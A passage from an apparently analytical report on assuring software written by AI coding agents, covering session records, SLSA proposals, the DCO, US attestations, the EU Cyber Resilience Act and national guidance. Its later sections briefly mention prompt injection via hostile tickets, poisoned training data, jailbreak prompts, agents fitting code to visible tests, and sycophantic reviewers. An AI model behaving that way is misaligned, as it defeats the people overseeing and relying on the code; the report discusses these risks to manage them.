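Missing sessions are harder to notice than false entries. Suppose the requester asked a chatbot in a browser which library to use and then told the agent to install it. The recording software wouldn't have captured that conversation, so the requester would appear from the record to have chosen the library alone. Kainan and Hershman advise companies not to treat a missing record as a pass. That works when the entire record is absent, but a gate can't detect one missing session among four unless there is other evidence of it.

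One remedy is to observe the agent from outside. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *AgentSight* with eBPF, a Linux feature that can monitor what programs do. They argue that existing tools capture either an agent's intentions, through its prompts, or its actions on the machine, but can't connect the two. A monitor in the operating system could detect that the agent contacted an unfamiliar server even if the session log omitted it. It wouldn't capture the requester's chatbot conversation if that happened on another computer.

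An outsider also can't test the record by repeating the work. A customer can rebuild some software packages from the same source and compare the results, but running the same prompt twice may produce different code, as the TODO Group points out. If the agent uses a shared count the second time, this doesn't disprove the record of the first session. The shop can verify that nobody changed the commit and that certain checks ran, but the log is the only evidence of how the agent reached its design.

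### Cost, privacy and retention

Kainan and Hershman describe their system's components but do not report running them, so the resources it would need in practice are unknown. A company with 800 developers who each merge 44 pull requests a month, close to the rate at the company that He and colleagues studied, would create about 35,000 records a month, many of which would refer to several logs. Nobody could read them all, so the company would need searchable storage and automatic rules.

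Simple rules can be checked by comparing fields, for example to confirm that the record names an owner or that the model is on an approved list. Other rules require judgment, such as whether the agent followed the architecture guidelines. Kainan and Hershman suggest having a model read the logs for these, and they call a general-purpose model the most flexible and most expensive option. The model reading the logs could also miss what the first agent missed. If the guidelines don't cover where to keep shared counts, it could correctly report that the rate limiter complied with them.

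The logs can contain sensitive material. If the agent opened a file of customer addresses while investigating slow orders, the full log would contain a copy. The log could also include passwords or trade secrets, and it gives managers a detailed record of how each engineer works.

Collecting less reduces these risks but makes the record less useful. gitvow removes sensitive details from its session notes. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, describes receipts that record decisions about an agent's actions without the prompts or data behind them. An investigator could learn from these receipts that a rule allowed the agent to install a library, but not why the agent tried to install it.

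A company can also keep the full logs for a limited time and then delete them. Kainan and Hershman count it as an advantage that the contents of signed records outlast the logs. The company would still know the model, the owner and the sessions involved, but it would have only a hash of each log, which is useful only for checking a surviving copy. The signed record can also keep too much, because the company can't remove an engineer's email address from it without invalidating the signature.

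How long to keep logs depends on how long flaws take to surface. The TODO Group imagines an auditor asking about a change several months after it was merged. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but Kainan and Hershman note that the rule doesn't automatically apply to a tool that helped develop another product. If logs are kept for only six months, a flaw that appears only when the shop adds its fifth server could easily surface after they have been deleted.

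### Competing formats

Attested Delivery counts at least four incompatible ways to record AI's part in a commit: Agent Trace, Git AI, git-creep and Assisted-by. Another is Pedigree's *Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft also based on in-toto, which classifies each commit as human, AI-assisted or autonomous and has a field for the human share of the work. AIIR, from Invariant Systems, issues a receipt for each commit. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) describes a growing number of proposals for signed receipts that show whether someone authorized an agent, which policy allowed an action or which person approved it.

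Some variety is reasonable, because a record of who wrote a line and a record of who authorized a payment have different uses. But the shop's customers can't write a rule such as "reject changes without a named reviewer" if every supplier uses different fields and defines "reviewer" differently. Attested Delivery argues against waiting for a common standard, because commits made in the meantime would have no record. A company that starts now can limit the risk of choosing the wrong format by keeping a few basic facts, such as the session ID and model version, in a plain form that it could later convert to whichever format becomes standard.

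Several people proposing formats also have a product to sell or have written the tool that would check the records. This gives them a reason to promote their own format instead of adopting someone else's, though it doesn't make the formats bad.

### Proposals to extend SLSA to agents

Two proposals in SLSA's public issue tracker would extend the standard, which many companies already use, to agents. In issue 1594, *SLSA levels for AI agent deployments*, the GitHub user razashariff suggests a new set of levels for agents. At Agent Level 1, the developer signs the agent's code and records hashes of its tool definitions. At Agent Level 3, the code, tools, model and configuration all have provenance that meets SLSA's Level 3.

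These levels would help a company confirm that nobody had tampered with its agent. But they apply to the agent as a product and provide no information about the code it writes. An agent at the highest level could still write code that keeps a separate count on each server.

The issue tracker marks the proposal as done, but SLSA's current version has no agent levels. The discussion led to a more relevant draft, an "agent-commit" build type that a participant known as arewm published in April 2026. It is a template for describing an agent's commit in a standard SLSA record. It covers the model, tools, restrictions and any helper agents, along with network, file and process activity observed through eBPF. The draft reached version 0.3 that month, but it appeared on arewm's personal website, not as part of SLSA.

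The exchange that followed settled how a record should refer to other parties' signed statements. In a proposed addition, *document ResourceDescriptor byproduct pattern*, tomjwxf (2026) explains arewm's view that the record should give each statement's address and hash instead of copying it in. If a separate supervisor program signs a receipt for each decision to allow or refuse an action, the main record's signature shouldn't appear to vouch for those receipts. Anyone checking the record can fetch the receipts and verify them against the supervisor's own key. Version 0.3 includes the pattern, according to tomjwxf, although arewm closed the pull request after rewriting the project's commits.

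In issue 1606, ScopeBlind asks SLSA to recognize agent hosts, the programs in which agents run, as build platforms. ScopeBlind's software signs a receipt for every tool call an agent makes. Each receipt includes the hash of the previous one, so deleting or inserting a step later breaks the chain. The receipts also record refusals. In ScopeBlind's example, an agent installs, builds and tests a package, and a rule then stops it from publishing the package without a person. ScopeBlind says its receipts already meet Levels 1 and 2, and that a signing key locked in hardware would bring them to Level 3.

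A chain of receipts is a better build log than an ordinary text file, and it could plausibly meet Level 1, which only requires a record. The claims that it meets higher levels are weaker. Level 2 requires a hosted platform, but an agent host may be a program on an engineer's laptop. VirtusLab defines the builder as the trusted platform responsible for a build, not simply the process that started it. Edera's *Your Laptop Is Not a Build System* adds that on a laptop, investigators have only what the agent's software logged, although Edera has a commercial interest in the alternative to laptops. At Level 3, storing the key in hardware would prevent an agent from copying it, but wouldn't prevent one build from contaminating the next.

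SLSA's maintainers show little sign of having taken up either request. OpenSSF's *Supply Chain Integrity WG Notes*, the minutes of the working group that oversees SLSA, list neither issue on an agenda between January and early May 2026, though SLSA's specification group meets separately. ScopeBlind cited existing integrations to support its case, but in late April Microsoft (2026) removed the company's material from one of its own toolkits and planned to rebuild any valuable ideas "properly".

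SLSA could reasonably adopt something like the agent-commit draft without accepting that an agent host is a build platform. An agent could write the rate limiter on a laptop, with a record of the session, and a hosted platform could then build the release as usual. Customers would get both records, but the build record's SLSA level wouldn't apply to the weaker session record.

### Tracking AI use or testing the result

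Many engineers would rather spend the effort on testing than on labeling agent-written code. Labeling a rate limiter "AI" doesn't change whether it works correctly. This view fits SLSA's principle of trusting code rather than individuals, since people can inspect code but not a colleague's intentions. Once agents write most changes, the label also barely narrows down where to look. If managers are suspicious of labeled changes, developers have a reason to leave the label off.

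This argument is largely right about a bare yes-or-no label. It works less well for records that identify the session and model version, because a company can use those to find every change affected by a compromised tool. Tests also examine only the code. Kainan and Hershman give the example of an agent that writes sound code but exposes passwords or reads personal data while working. The finished commit would pass every test, and only a record of the session could show what had happened.

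Provenance records also help customers interpret test results, because a passing result doesn't show whether the agent or a separate verifier wrote the tests.

If a team can do only one of the two, independent tests will prevent more harm than detailed session logs, which mostly help after something has gone wrong. Adding a session ID and a model version to each commit takes little effort. Full signed logs are easier to justify for code that handles payments or customer data, and for other code where an investigation is likely to matter. Whatever a team records about the agent, it should also record how it tested the change. For the rate limiter, an entry showing that the tests ran on a single server would have helped the auditor more than the name of the model.

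## Signed promises by contributors and suppliers

Signing a promise takes far less effort than collecting and reading detailed records of an agent's work. A person or company states that something is true and accepts the consequences if it isn't. People who rely on the statement don't have to check it every time, because the signer has a reason to check it first. This works only if the signer can find out whether the statement is true, which was easier when signers usually wrote the code themselves.

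### What a Signed-off-by line certifies

An open-source project needs the right to distribute code that strangers send it. If a contributor copies code from an employer, the employer may later demand that the project remove it. The Linux kernel and many other projects therefore ask contributors to accept the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement about where a change came from. A contributor accepts it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with a name and email address to the commit message.

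Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* contains the full certificate. The contributor certifies that at least one of these is true:

- They created the change "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it under the project's license.
- The change builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has an open-source license allowing them to submit it.
- Someone else who certified the change gave it to them directly, and they haven't modified it.

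The certificate covers the right to submit code, not the code's quality. A contributor could truthfully sign off on a rate limiter that wrongly keeps a separate count on each server.

Agent-written code fits none of the options well. Under the first option, a requester who typed one sentence may not have created any part of the change, although editing the agent's code would strengthen the claim to have done so. Under the second, the agent may have reproduced code from its training data, which the requester can't see. The words "to the best of my knowledge" protect an honest contributor, but they do little for the project if the contributor had no way of knowing where the code came from. The third option requires another person to have certified the code, and an agent is not a person.

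### Rules for AI contributions to open-source projects

The Linux kernel project accepts agent-written code, but only a person can sign off on it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding Signed-off-by lines because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licensing rules, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility. Requiring review goes further than the DCO, which doesn't mention it.

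The rule makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't help that person find out where the code came from. Even a careful reader won't notice that an agent has copied a function unless they recognize the original.

The project also can't easily tell whether people follow the rule. As with commit signatures, an agent on an engineer's machine can have Git add the line in the engineer's name. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the policy to a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, where Sasha Levin pushed for a documented consensus. Levin promised to write the rules down but did not commit to enforcing them.

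For bug fixes, the kernel project asks for evidence as well as a promise. An agent that finds a non-trivial bug should try to write a reproducer, which demonstrates the bug. It should then test its fix, report anything it could not build or test, and let a person submit the fix. According to the documentation, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. A maintainer can run a reproducer without having to trust the sender.

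Fedora, a Linux distribution, defines the contributor as the author in its policy, which Attested Delivery quotes as "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable". The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, also permits AI-generated contributions. In its guidance, it advises contributors to check that the AI tool's terms don't conflict with the project's license, and to get permission for any third-party material in the output. Contributors can read the terms, but recognizing third-party material is as hard for them as it is for kernel contributors.

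Some projects have decided that contributors can't honestly make this promise about AI-generated code. In 2025 the QEMU project, which develops a hardware emulator, adopted a policy of declining AI-generated contributions. It reasoned that contributors couldn't back up their DCO statements while the legal status of AI output was unsettled. In 2024 the NetBSD operating system project began to presume that such code was tainted and to require written approval for it from its core developers.

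Under a ban on AI, contributors don't have to certify something they don't know. But the ban relies on their promise that they haven't used it, which a project can't verify either. Agents are unlikely to enforce the ban, since the agents in the study of contribution rules never followed a rule that required them to refuse the work.

### What a kernel reviewer promises

A reviewer who clicks "approve" on GitHub doesn't state what they did. A kernel reviewer who offers a Reviewed-by line makes several specific claims under their own name:

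- They carried out a technical review of whether the change is suitable and ready for the kernel.
- They told the submitter about any problems or questions and are satisfied with the response.
- They believe the change is worthwhile and free of known issues that would argue against including it.
- They do not guarantee that it will work, unless they explicitly say so.

The kernel project also has a less formal line, Acked-by, for people who have looked at a change and accept all or part of it. Later readers can then distinguish a full technical review from general agreement. If the author later alters the change substantially, they should usually remove the Reviewed-by line and mention the removal.

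Most of these claims mean the same thing whoever wrote the code. The exception is the claim that the reviewer is satisfied with the submitter's response, which means less if an agent wrote that response.

A Reviewed-by line makes a careless reviewer responsible for a specific false statement, although, like an approval, it doesn't prove that a review took place. This responsibility matters in the kernel project because maintainers are more likely to accept a change with a line from someone known for thorough reviews, so reviewers have a reputation to protect. The online shop could easily use the same wording on its own approvals, though its engineers might soon add it out of habit.

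### The US supplier declaration

Companies can make similar promises about whole products. After a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies in 2022 to use certain software only if its producer had declared that it followed practices drawn from the SSDF. In March 2024, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced a common form for these declarations, the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*.

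The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, uses a version titled *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024). The chief executive either signs it or delegates the signing to an employee who has authority to bind the company. The signer attests that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company "presently makes consistent use" of the listed practices. Willfully giving false information may be a crime.

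A company could submit an approved outside assessor's report instead of a signature. If the company could not attest to some practices, an agency could still use its software after the company listed those practices, described how it was reducing the risks and supplied a plan to fix the gaps.

A declaration can cover a single product or the whole company. It applies to future versions until the company notifies the agencies that its practices no longer conform. A company that signed in 2024, when its engineers wrote nearly all of its code, would not have to send a new declaration after switching to agent-written code if it still followed the listed practices.

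The declaration has since become optional. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a plan to write the collection of these forms into federal procurement rules, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts. OMB then ended the government-wide requirement on January 23, 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and made each agency head responsible for choosing suitable checks. Agencies may still use the form, refer to the SSDF or require an SBOM in their contracts. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. A supplier may therefore have to sign the declaration for one agency and answer different questions from another.

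### Whether an officer can truthfully sign

Suppose the shop sells its ordering software to an agency that still uses the form, and agents wrote and reviewed most of the code. The officer who signs the form must vouch for four assertions.

| Assertion | Can it be true if agents wrote and reviewed the code? | What the officer should find out |
|---|---|---|
| The company develops and builds the software in secure environments | Yes | Which systems and credentials the agents can reach |
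| It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy | Yes | Whether anything checks the packages that agents install |
| It maintains provenance for internal code and outside components "to the greatest extent feasible" | Yes, but the standard may be rising | Whether the company can find every change a given agent made |
| It checks for vulnerabilities and deals with those it finds | Yes | Whether the checks ran, and which kinds of flaw they can miss |

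In the assertion about secure environments, the company says that it separates them, audits access, requires multi-factor authentication and encrypts credentials. None of this depends on who wrote the code. But the company must also document and minimize the use of software products that create "undue risk" in its development environments. A coding agent with access to production passwords could be such a product, so the officer needs to know what access the agents have.

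For the supply chain, the supplier asserts on the form that it uses "automated tools or comparable processes" to address the security of internal code and outside components. An installer that blocks unapproved packages would support this assertion, but relying on agents to check packages would not, because the assistants in Shan's study rarely looked at a project's security records.

The provenance assertion explicitly covers internal code, and what is "feasible" depends on the available tools. When engineers wrote the code by hand, a company could keep little more than a commit history with their names. A company can now easily add a session ID and model version to each commit, so an officer whose company records neither will find it harder to claim that it keeps provenance to the greatest feasible extent. The form doesn't define that phrase, and a company could reasonably answer that full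 session logs cost too much or expose too much personal data.

The vulnerability assertion also calls for automated tools or comparable processes to run before each release and on an ongoing basis. An AI reviewer plausibly qualifies. The form's appendix links this assertion to the SSDF's code review tasks, but those allow tools to do the review. PO.2.2, the training task, does not appear in the appendix.

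An officer could therefore truthfully sign the whole form even if no person had read the code. The officer does not attest that a person wrote, read or understood it, though an agency official who receives the form may well assume so.

The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" makes the declaration easy to sign truthfully. Chief executives never knew every line of the code and relied on what engineers told them. If the engineers now rely on reports from agents and dashboards, the officer can be wrong without anyone having lied. At the healthcare practice that Ferris and Bonilla studied, one audit stopped running and produced no error. An officer there could have sincerely declared that the checks ran on an ongoing basis. GSA estimates that the form takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, including gathering the data, which leaves little time to discover such a problem.

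The declaration covers only code "developed by the producer" and not third-party components, but excluding the agent's work on that basis would be hard to defend. The agent wrote the rate limiter at the shop's request, inside the shop's repository, and vendors' terms generally give the customer ownership of such output.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets mandatory security requirements for hardware and software products, which apply whether or not a company has promised to meet them. It places most of the duties on the manufacturer. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

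Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the act covers software supplied for people to run themselves, and generally not services that run remotely. The shop's website alone would probably fall outside it. But the act also covers remote processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions. If the shop supplies a phone app that can't place orders without the ordering service, the service and its rate limiter could be covered, though the pipeline that builds the software would not be.

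The manufacturer has to assess the product's security risks, exercise due diligence over the components it integrates, test the product regularly and handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. None of these duties depends on who or what wrote the code. According to Orrick, the manufacturer can't base the acceptable level of risk on its own tolerance or on cost, so the shop couldn't excuse a missing check by saying that its agents produce too much code to review. The manufacturer must also review whether new threats call for new tests, rather than just repeat the old ones.

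For open-source software, the CRA holds responsible whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development and releases. Contributors who send code but don't control releases are not responsible. The DCO instead has each contributor make a promise about their own change. A maintainer who merges a stranger's agent-written change can therefore have legal duties for it under the CRA, even if the contributor signed off on it.

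The main obligations apply from December 11, 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. These deadlines could be harder to meet if nobody at the company understands the code, because its engineers would first have to learn how the faulty part works.

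The European Commission published guidance on the act in July 2026. It is not binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to use it to interpret the rules consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* lists topics including open-source software, risk assessment and product updates, but not AI-written code. Orrick's summary mentions AI only in connection with the EU's separate AI Act. The Commission may have seen no need for special rules, since the manufacturer's duties don't depend on who or what wrote the code.

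A manufacturer may also have to compensate people harmed by a defective product. Freshfields notes that the EU's new product liability rules apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The rules expressly cover software, and they require an injured person to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

### What the vendors' terms leave to the user

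If the rate limiter fails, the shop may try to recover some of its losses from the agent's vendor. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) suggests that this will often be difficult. The study covered the February 2026 versions of 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. Two researchers independently read the documents for clauses on ownership, responsibility, data and delegated use, then discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

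The nine providers generally give users whatever rights the provider has in the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms, for example, give users ownership of the output but require them to evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate. GitHub's terms require users to ensure that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe other people's rights. Cursor and Replit also require users to cover certain losses or legal claims against the company.

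Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or an amount based on what the user paid, whichever is greater. Business customers can get better terms. OpenAI's enterprise contracts offer some protection against claims over output, but not if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

OpenAI also prohibits users from presenting its models' output as human-generated. A contributor who signs the DCO as the creator of a change that ChatGPT wrote could therefore break OpenAI's terms too, unless they disclose the tool, for example with an Assisted-by label.

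Treude argues that these terms made sense when the model was a sophisticated autocomplete and a person decided on each suggestion. They treat an agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent, no matter how much the agent decided on its own. The terms don't distinguish between the shop's engineer asking for rate limiting and the agent deciding to keep the count on each server. Treude also found that the products rarely display these obligations, so many developers may see them only when they create an account.

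*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found a similar pattern in the terms of generative AI services more broadly. All the terms it examined made users liable for outputs, and none explained how users could understand or control the way their inputs led to that liability.

### Whether liability makes authorship irrelevant

Some people conclude that assurance standards don't need to address who wrote the code. Software companies have long been responsible for code written by contractors who have since left. A company that pays for failures has a reason to choose the checks that work best, and its customers don't have to understand its process. Leaving authorship out of the standards also avoids rules about agents that would be out of date within a year.

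A company's incentive to test its software depends on how much of the loss from a failure it would bear. Suppose that testing the rate limiter on four servers costs $300 and lowers the chance of a $50,000 outage by one percentage point. The test prevents $500 in expected losses, so a company that would bear the whole loss should run it. If its contracts leave 60% of the loss with customers, the company saves only $200 and has a financial reason to skip the test.

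The company also has to know roughly what the risk is. An engineer who wrote the rate limiter might have worried about the separate counts and asked for the test. If an agent wrote it and nobody read it, the company may not know there is anything to test for. Liability still gives the company an incentive to find out, but only if it has a practical way to do so.

Critics object that liability assigns blame without giving anyone the means to check. Farrag and Saber connect this to Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The objection is strongest for individuals. A volunteer who signs the DCO can't inspect a model's training data, and an engineer whose manager expects twice as many changes can't read them all. Holding them fully responsible may discourage some careless submissions, but it can't give them the knowledge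 they lack.

It is much weaker against a manufacturer. The shop can hire testers, limit what its agents may do or release fewer changes, and the CRA gives it legal reasons to consider these steps. Liability and technical controls then support each other, because a shop that may have to pay for a failure has a reason to get better evidence.

But liability usually takes effect after the customer has been harmed. A refund to a hospital can't undo a missed appointment, and a small supplier may not be able to pay for a large failure. Before buying, the hospital needs to know which checks the supplier ran, and a signed general declaration doesn't provide that information.

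Suppliers could attach evidence to their promises. The US form already accepts an outside assessment, and the *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a chapter on attestations that machines can process. The shop could promise to load-test its rate limiter on as many servers as it uses in production and to publish the results with each release. Its officer could sign that promise without guessing, and customers could check the results before relying on the software.

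## What governments and standards bodies have proposed

Official documents give a supplier little help in deciding what evidence to collect to support its promises if agents wrote the code. NIST is revising the SSDF, but the draft doesn't mention AI. Canada has published advice on building software with AI tools, and open-source foundations are drafting a policy on AI contributions. Almost all of this is voluntary.

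### The unfinished revision of the SSDF

The revision stems from Executive Order 14306, a cybersecurity order President Trump signed in June 2025. The order called for a preliminary update by December 1 and a final version within 120 days, according to GovWin IQ's *Trump's Cybersecurity Order Adjusts Requirements for Software, AI and Other Technologies*. NIST published the draft on December 17 and took comments until the end of January. In slides about the update, NIST gave March 31, 2026, as the date for the final version.

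NIST missed that date. Its project page, updated on April 13, still listed version 1.1 as final, and the agency doesn't appear to have announced a final version 1.2 since. Companies that follow the final text are therefore using a framework from February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released.

Finishing the SSDF draft by Booth and colleagues would not bring agents into the framework, because the draft's practices, examples and questions for reviewers never mention AI. The structure of the executive order may explain this. NIST's list of its tasks under the order puts the SSDF under third-party software supply chains and AI security under a separate heading, which includes a task on datasets for cyber defense.

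The draft mainly adds two practices, PO.6 on continuous improvement and PS.4 on reliable updates. Their seven tasks apply regardless of who wrote the code. The online shop could use most of them on its ordering service, but the results for the rate limiter would be mixed.

| Task | What it calls for | Effect on the rate limiter's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| PO.6.1 | Improve development environments as threats change and new tools arrive | The shop might start logging what its agents do |
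| PO.6.2 | Look for new tools and techniques that help avoid errors | After the failure, the shop might add tests on several servers |
| PO.6.3 | Improve the response to vulnerabilities and review past decisions | The shop would reconsider any decision to leave the flaw in place |
| PS.4.1 | Test every release thoroughly | A test on four servers would catch the flaw before release |
| PS.4.2 | Release updates in stages | A first stage on one server would hide the flaw |
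| PS.4.3 | Make it possible to undo an update | The shop could remove the faulty limiter, but would then have no limit at all |
| PS.4.4 | Keep the update system itself reliable | None |

PO.6.1 comes closest to covering agents, because it applies "as new tools are included in the development process". One of its examples recommends logs that allow "quick reconstruction of security-related actions", which a record of an agent's session could provide. But an organization could also carry out the task by updating a malware scanner.

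PS.4.1 is more useful against the flaw itself, because an example recommends testing with configurations that match customers' actual or expected installations. Such testing would have exposed the separate counts even if no one knew that an agent wrote them.

Organizations outside government can choose whether to use the SSDF, unless a contract requires it. The procurement rule that the Trump administration dropped in 2025 would have required software vendors to submit development artifacts as proof that they followed the framework, GovWin IQ reports. Those artifacts might have shown federal buyers which checks people had done and which they had left to machines.

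### Why SP 800-218A does not fill the gap

NIST published SP 800-218A, a supplement to the SSDF, in July 2024, according to NIST's SSDF news page. Its additions are specific to developing AI models, although the mention of generative AI in its title could suggest that it also covers code written by such tools.

The company that trained the model behind the shop's coding agent could follow the supplement. The shop, however, is using a model to write an ordinary program, and it needs to know who should review that program, how independent the tests should be and what to record about the agent's work. Advice on developing models more securely doesn't cover these questions.

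### NIST's work on pipelines and agents

Two of NIST's other projects could eventually cover coding agents in more detail. The executive order, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), instructed NIST to form an industry consortium by August 1, 2025, to develop guidance on putting the SSDF into practice. The resulting project at the NCCoE includes 14 technology companies and demonstrates DevSecOps, which means building security checks into the pipeline that develops, tests and releases software.

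The project's guidelines are a "live document" that NIST will keep updating. The first example uses a pipeline on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The public could comment until April 24, 2026. NIST's *New Live Guidelines for Secure Software Development, Security, and Operations Practices* announces the release without mentioning coding agents, but it promises an analysis that breaks the SSDF's tasks into smaller, more specific ones. That analysis would be a good place to settle whether an AI reviewer can perform a peer review or whether its work counts only as code analysis.

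The second project is a set of AI "overlays" for SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to use. NIST proposed the set in August 2025. An overlay selects and adjusts controls for a particular situation, and the proposal included overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. Because agencies already use the catalogue, an overlay could affect them faster than a new framework would. The 2025 order also required an update to the catalogue itself, which NIST issued the same month, but that update concerned how to deploy patches securely.

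NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. It is a program of work and imposes no requirements. Like the NCCoE's project on agent identity, it could make agents easier to identify and control without settling how far to trust their code.

Early in 2026 NIST also asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its questions focused on threats such as instructions hidden in material an agent reads, poisoned training data, and agents that satisfy a stated goal in a way nobody intended. NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in March. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, summarizes them.

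Most of this concerns the safety of the agent as a system. Good answers could keep a hostile support ticket from taking over the shop's agent, but the shop still wouldn't know how to check the rate limiter. The overlap with checking code is greatest where agents satisfy a goal in unintended ways, as when an agent writes code to fit its visible tests.

Commenters most often asked NIST to extend its existing documents, including SP 800-53 and SP 800-218A, instead of creating a separate framework. Amazon, Microsoft and the trade group USTelecom were among those that made this request. Several other companies argued that at least one safeguard should sit outside the model and follow fixed rules, since attackers can often use prompts to get a model to do things it would otherwise refuse to do.

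Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. If the shop's agent deleted customer orders using only the access it had been given, investigators might find no intruder and no stolen password to cancel.

### Canada's guidance on vibe coding

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security directly addressed the use of AI to write software in *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)*, issued on October 26, 2026. The document defines vibe coding as generating code from plain-language instructions. Its intended readers include people who use AI coding tools and those who oversee them, such as compliance staff. It is guidance and creates no legal duties.

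Its starting point is that the user remains responsible for directing the work and validating the code the tool generates. Organizations should require more review, testing and approval for code that carries more risk. A prototype or an internal tool without sensitive data carries less risk than an authentication tool that handles passwords or personal information.

The rate limiter falls between these examples. It handles no passwords, but it protects the ordering service, which the whole shop depends on. A manager who considered only data would probably rate the change low-risk, while one who considered an outage during a holiday sale might require a second reviewer. The guidance leaves that decision to the organization.

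For complex work, the Centre recommends a series of prompts, because each step gives the user a chance to plan, test and validate. The shop's engineer could ask for a design, check where it keeps the count, and only then ask for code. This resembles the plan approval that some coding tools offer.

In its advice on review, the Centre warns about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. An engineer who asks "This will work on all our servers, won't it?" may get a yes because the question is leading. The Centre suggests neutral questions, such as "Where does this code store the count?" It also warns against treating the AI's agreement as proof that the code is correct or secure.

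That warning matters for any control that accepts an AI reviewer's verdict. If the requester writes the reviewer's instructions, the wording could make approval more likely, even unintentionally. A fixed set of neutral review questions would reduce this problem, especially if someone other than the requester wrote them.

The Centre lists code provenance as a cybersecurity risk, along with supply chain integrity, information leaks and malware embedded in libraries. The Developer Certificate of Origin, by contrast, treats provenance mainly as a question of legal rights. Both the security and legal problems arise when the origin of code is uncertain, because a requester who can't tell whether an agent copied a function also can't tell whether the original had a known flaw.

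The guidance describes vibe coding as a hands-on process in which a person prompts, reviews and approves. Many coding agents no longer work that way. An agent that works on a ticket overnight and pushes a finished branch in the morning has made dozens of choices that nobody reviewed individually. The advice still applies to the finished branch, but the person has to validate everything at once.

The Centre also acknowledges that users with little programming experience can build software this way, but that production-ready code still takes technical expertise. An organization therefore can't follow the spirit of the advice by naming just any employee as the responsible user. The operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied had no formal training and had to build an elaborate set of checks to compensate.

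### Other national guidance

The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, published joint recommendations on AI coding assistants in 2024, before agents were common. They advised developers to check generated code and be able to reproduce it, which is a stricter requirement than approving it. They also recommended that companies expand their quality assurance teams to match developers' productivity gains. Few official documents address the mismatch between writing and reviewing code so directly. The advice is hard to follow, though. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output grew much faster than the number of reviewers.

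The UK government's 2025 Software Security Code of Practice is a voluntary code for companies that sell software. One of its principles is to follow an established secure development framework. A company that chose the SSDF would be following a framework that doesn't mention agents.

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It covers agents in general and recommends that organizations define points at which a person must approve an agent's action, especially if the action is risky or hard to reverse. For a software team, the release of a change to customers would be an obvious point to require approval.

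Since September 2025, China has required online services to label AI-generated content such as text, images, audio and video. The rules are meant to keep the public from mistaking synthetic content for the real thing. They don't name program code, so buyers of Chinese software probably can't rely on them to find out which functions an agent wrote.

### OpenSSF's guide and the planned contribution policy

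Open-source projects can't rely on a manager to oversee every contributor. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) offers them practical advice. The guide comes from two bodies that support open-source software, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF).

The guide acknowledges that any contributor might use AI for any part of a contribution and that nobody can be sure of recognizing it, so it recommends that each project publish its position on AI-generated material, including the kinds it won't accept. OpenSSF, CNCF and other foundations are working on an AI contribution policy that projects could use. As an example, the guide links to the rules of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines.

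A published position helps honest contributors comply and gives maintainers something to cite when they reject a change, but it provides no way to detect people who ignore it.

Under the guide, people who report vulnerabilities should disclose whether and how they used AI. They should also privately supply a demonstration of the flaw, a proposed fix where possible, and test cases that would reveal the flaw if it returned. A maintainer can run the demonstration without knowing anything about the reporter, much as a kernel maintainer can run a reproducer.

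The guide also recommends that projects write down their threat model, which describes how people are meant to use the software, what could go wrong and which uses the project doesn't support. Human contributors often learned these things through months of discussion, but an agent sees them only if they are written where it will look. If the ordering service's threat model had included the sentence "customers' requests may reach any of four servers", the agent would have had the fact it needed.

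### What the proposals require

These documents and the comments to NIST contain four kinds of requirement. Each replaces a different fact that a human author used to supply for controls.

| Requirement | Where it appears | Assumption it repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
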